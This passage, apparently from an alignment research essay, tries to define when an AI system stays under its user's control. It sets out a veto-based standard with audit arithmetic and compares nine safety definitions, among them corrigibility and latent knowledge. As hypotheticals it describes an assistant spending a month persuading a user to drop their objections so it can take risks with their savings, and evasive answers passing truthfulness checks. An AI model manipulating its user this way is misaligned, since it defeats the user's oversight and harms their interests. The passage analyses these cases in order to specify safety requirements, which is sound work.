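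"Never" is also too strict, since a user might veto a choice of font. We could count only vetoes that the user would insist on even if it meant abandoning the task, and allow one per 1,000 actions. A system that takes 10,000 actions a day could then do ten seriously unwelcome things daily, so we would also have to assume that the stakes are low.

A system that does nothing would pass. We could prevent this by requiring it to complete 95 percent of the tasks that are possible without a veto, but then somebody would have to work out which tasks those are.

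The system could also change the user's mind. An assistant could spend a month persuading someone that losses don't matter so that they will let it put their savings into a risky fund. Judging its actions by the user's earlier standards prevents this. But then anything the user has learned from the assistant no longer counts, even if it was good advice.

Nobody can observe what a user would have vetoed. Auditors could pick actions at random, explain them to the user and record any vetoes, but they can only explain actions they understand. To be 95 percent confident that the veto rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 actions with no vetoes. At five minutes per action, this would take 250 hours of the user's time.

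Finally, a user's veto doesn't prevent harm that the user wants, since a poisoner has no reason to veto help with a poisoning. Carlsmith doesn't count it as going rogue when an AI does harm that its user intended, so a definition concerned only with loss of control can leave such cases out if it does so explicitly. To cover them, we would have to give someone else a veto as well, and the system would then refuse some of its user's requests.

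Leaving misuse aside, the repaired definition is: "On tasks of a stated kind, when this model uses these tools, at most one in 1,000 of its actions is one that its user would firmly veto if they knew what the model knew and judged by their earlier standards, and the model completes 95 percent of the tasks that can be done without such an action." This is far less appealing than the original, and it isn't ready for assurance because nobody can yet reliably find out what a model knew. But researchers could work separately on that problem, on the audits and on protecting the user's standards.

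### The nine cases compared

| Case | Applies to | Main strength | Main weakness | Best current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | A training method | Clear failures | Little evidence about what a real model "knows" | Refuting proposals |
| Rare failures | A method of estimation | Measurable error and cost | No definition of catastrophe | Dividing work |
| Low and high stakes | A model and its retraining | Stated assumptions | Doesn't cover high stakes | Dividing work |
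| Causal incentives | A model of an agent and its environment | Shows routes for influencing the standard | Trained systems may not fit the model | Refuting designs |
| Overseer approval | An agent's actions or goal | Rules out some clearly bad goals | Nobody can check an idealized verdict | Refuting proposals |
| Corrigibility | An agent and the people who can stop it | Testable response to shutdown requests | Manipulation is hard to define | Refuting designs |
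| Truthfulness | A model's statements | Outsiders can check many of them | Silence or evasion can pass | Dividing work |
| Myopia | A training objective | Anyone can read it in the code | The trained system may have longer aims | Limited assurance about what training rewards |
| Planted answers | A detection method | Known right answers | Natural problems may differ | Refuting methods |

Definitions that are easy to check tend to be only weakly linked to preventing harm. Requiring a model to report its latent knowledge honestly, or to act in ways a wise overseer would approve of, would protect people from a lot of harm, but these requirements are the hardest to check.

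### Whether the requirements should wait

Some researchers would postpone much of this work until a solution is in sight. Winer says productive work on what to align a model to requires a strong understanding of how ARC's methods would work. Christiano and colleagues took a similar view of formally defining the ELK problem.

Cryptography gives some reason to wait before settling on a definition. Rogaway says that first attempts at a definition often contain errors, and that definitions are best judged in retrospect, by how many people use them and what those people find. Garbled circuits, a technique for computing with hidden data, went about 25 years and more than a thousand papers without a definition of what they were supposed to achieve.

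When Rogaway and his co-authors finally wrote a definition, they found that some papers had wrongly assumed the usual technique worked against attackers who choose whom to corrupt as they go. The definition also helped them make the technique much faster. Cryptographers could correct those papers afterwards, but a mistake about a powerful AI system might be impossible to reverse.

Waiting to write a full account of good behaviour seems reasonable, since a premature one would probably be wrong. There is much less reason to wait before specifying clear failures and stating assumptions, because researchers can use these now and revise them easily. A developer that waits to define failure until it has a model to release will also be tempted to choose a standard that the model meets.
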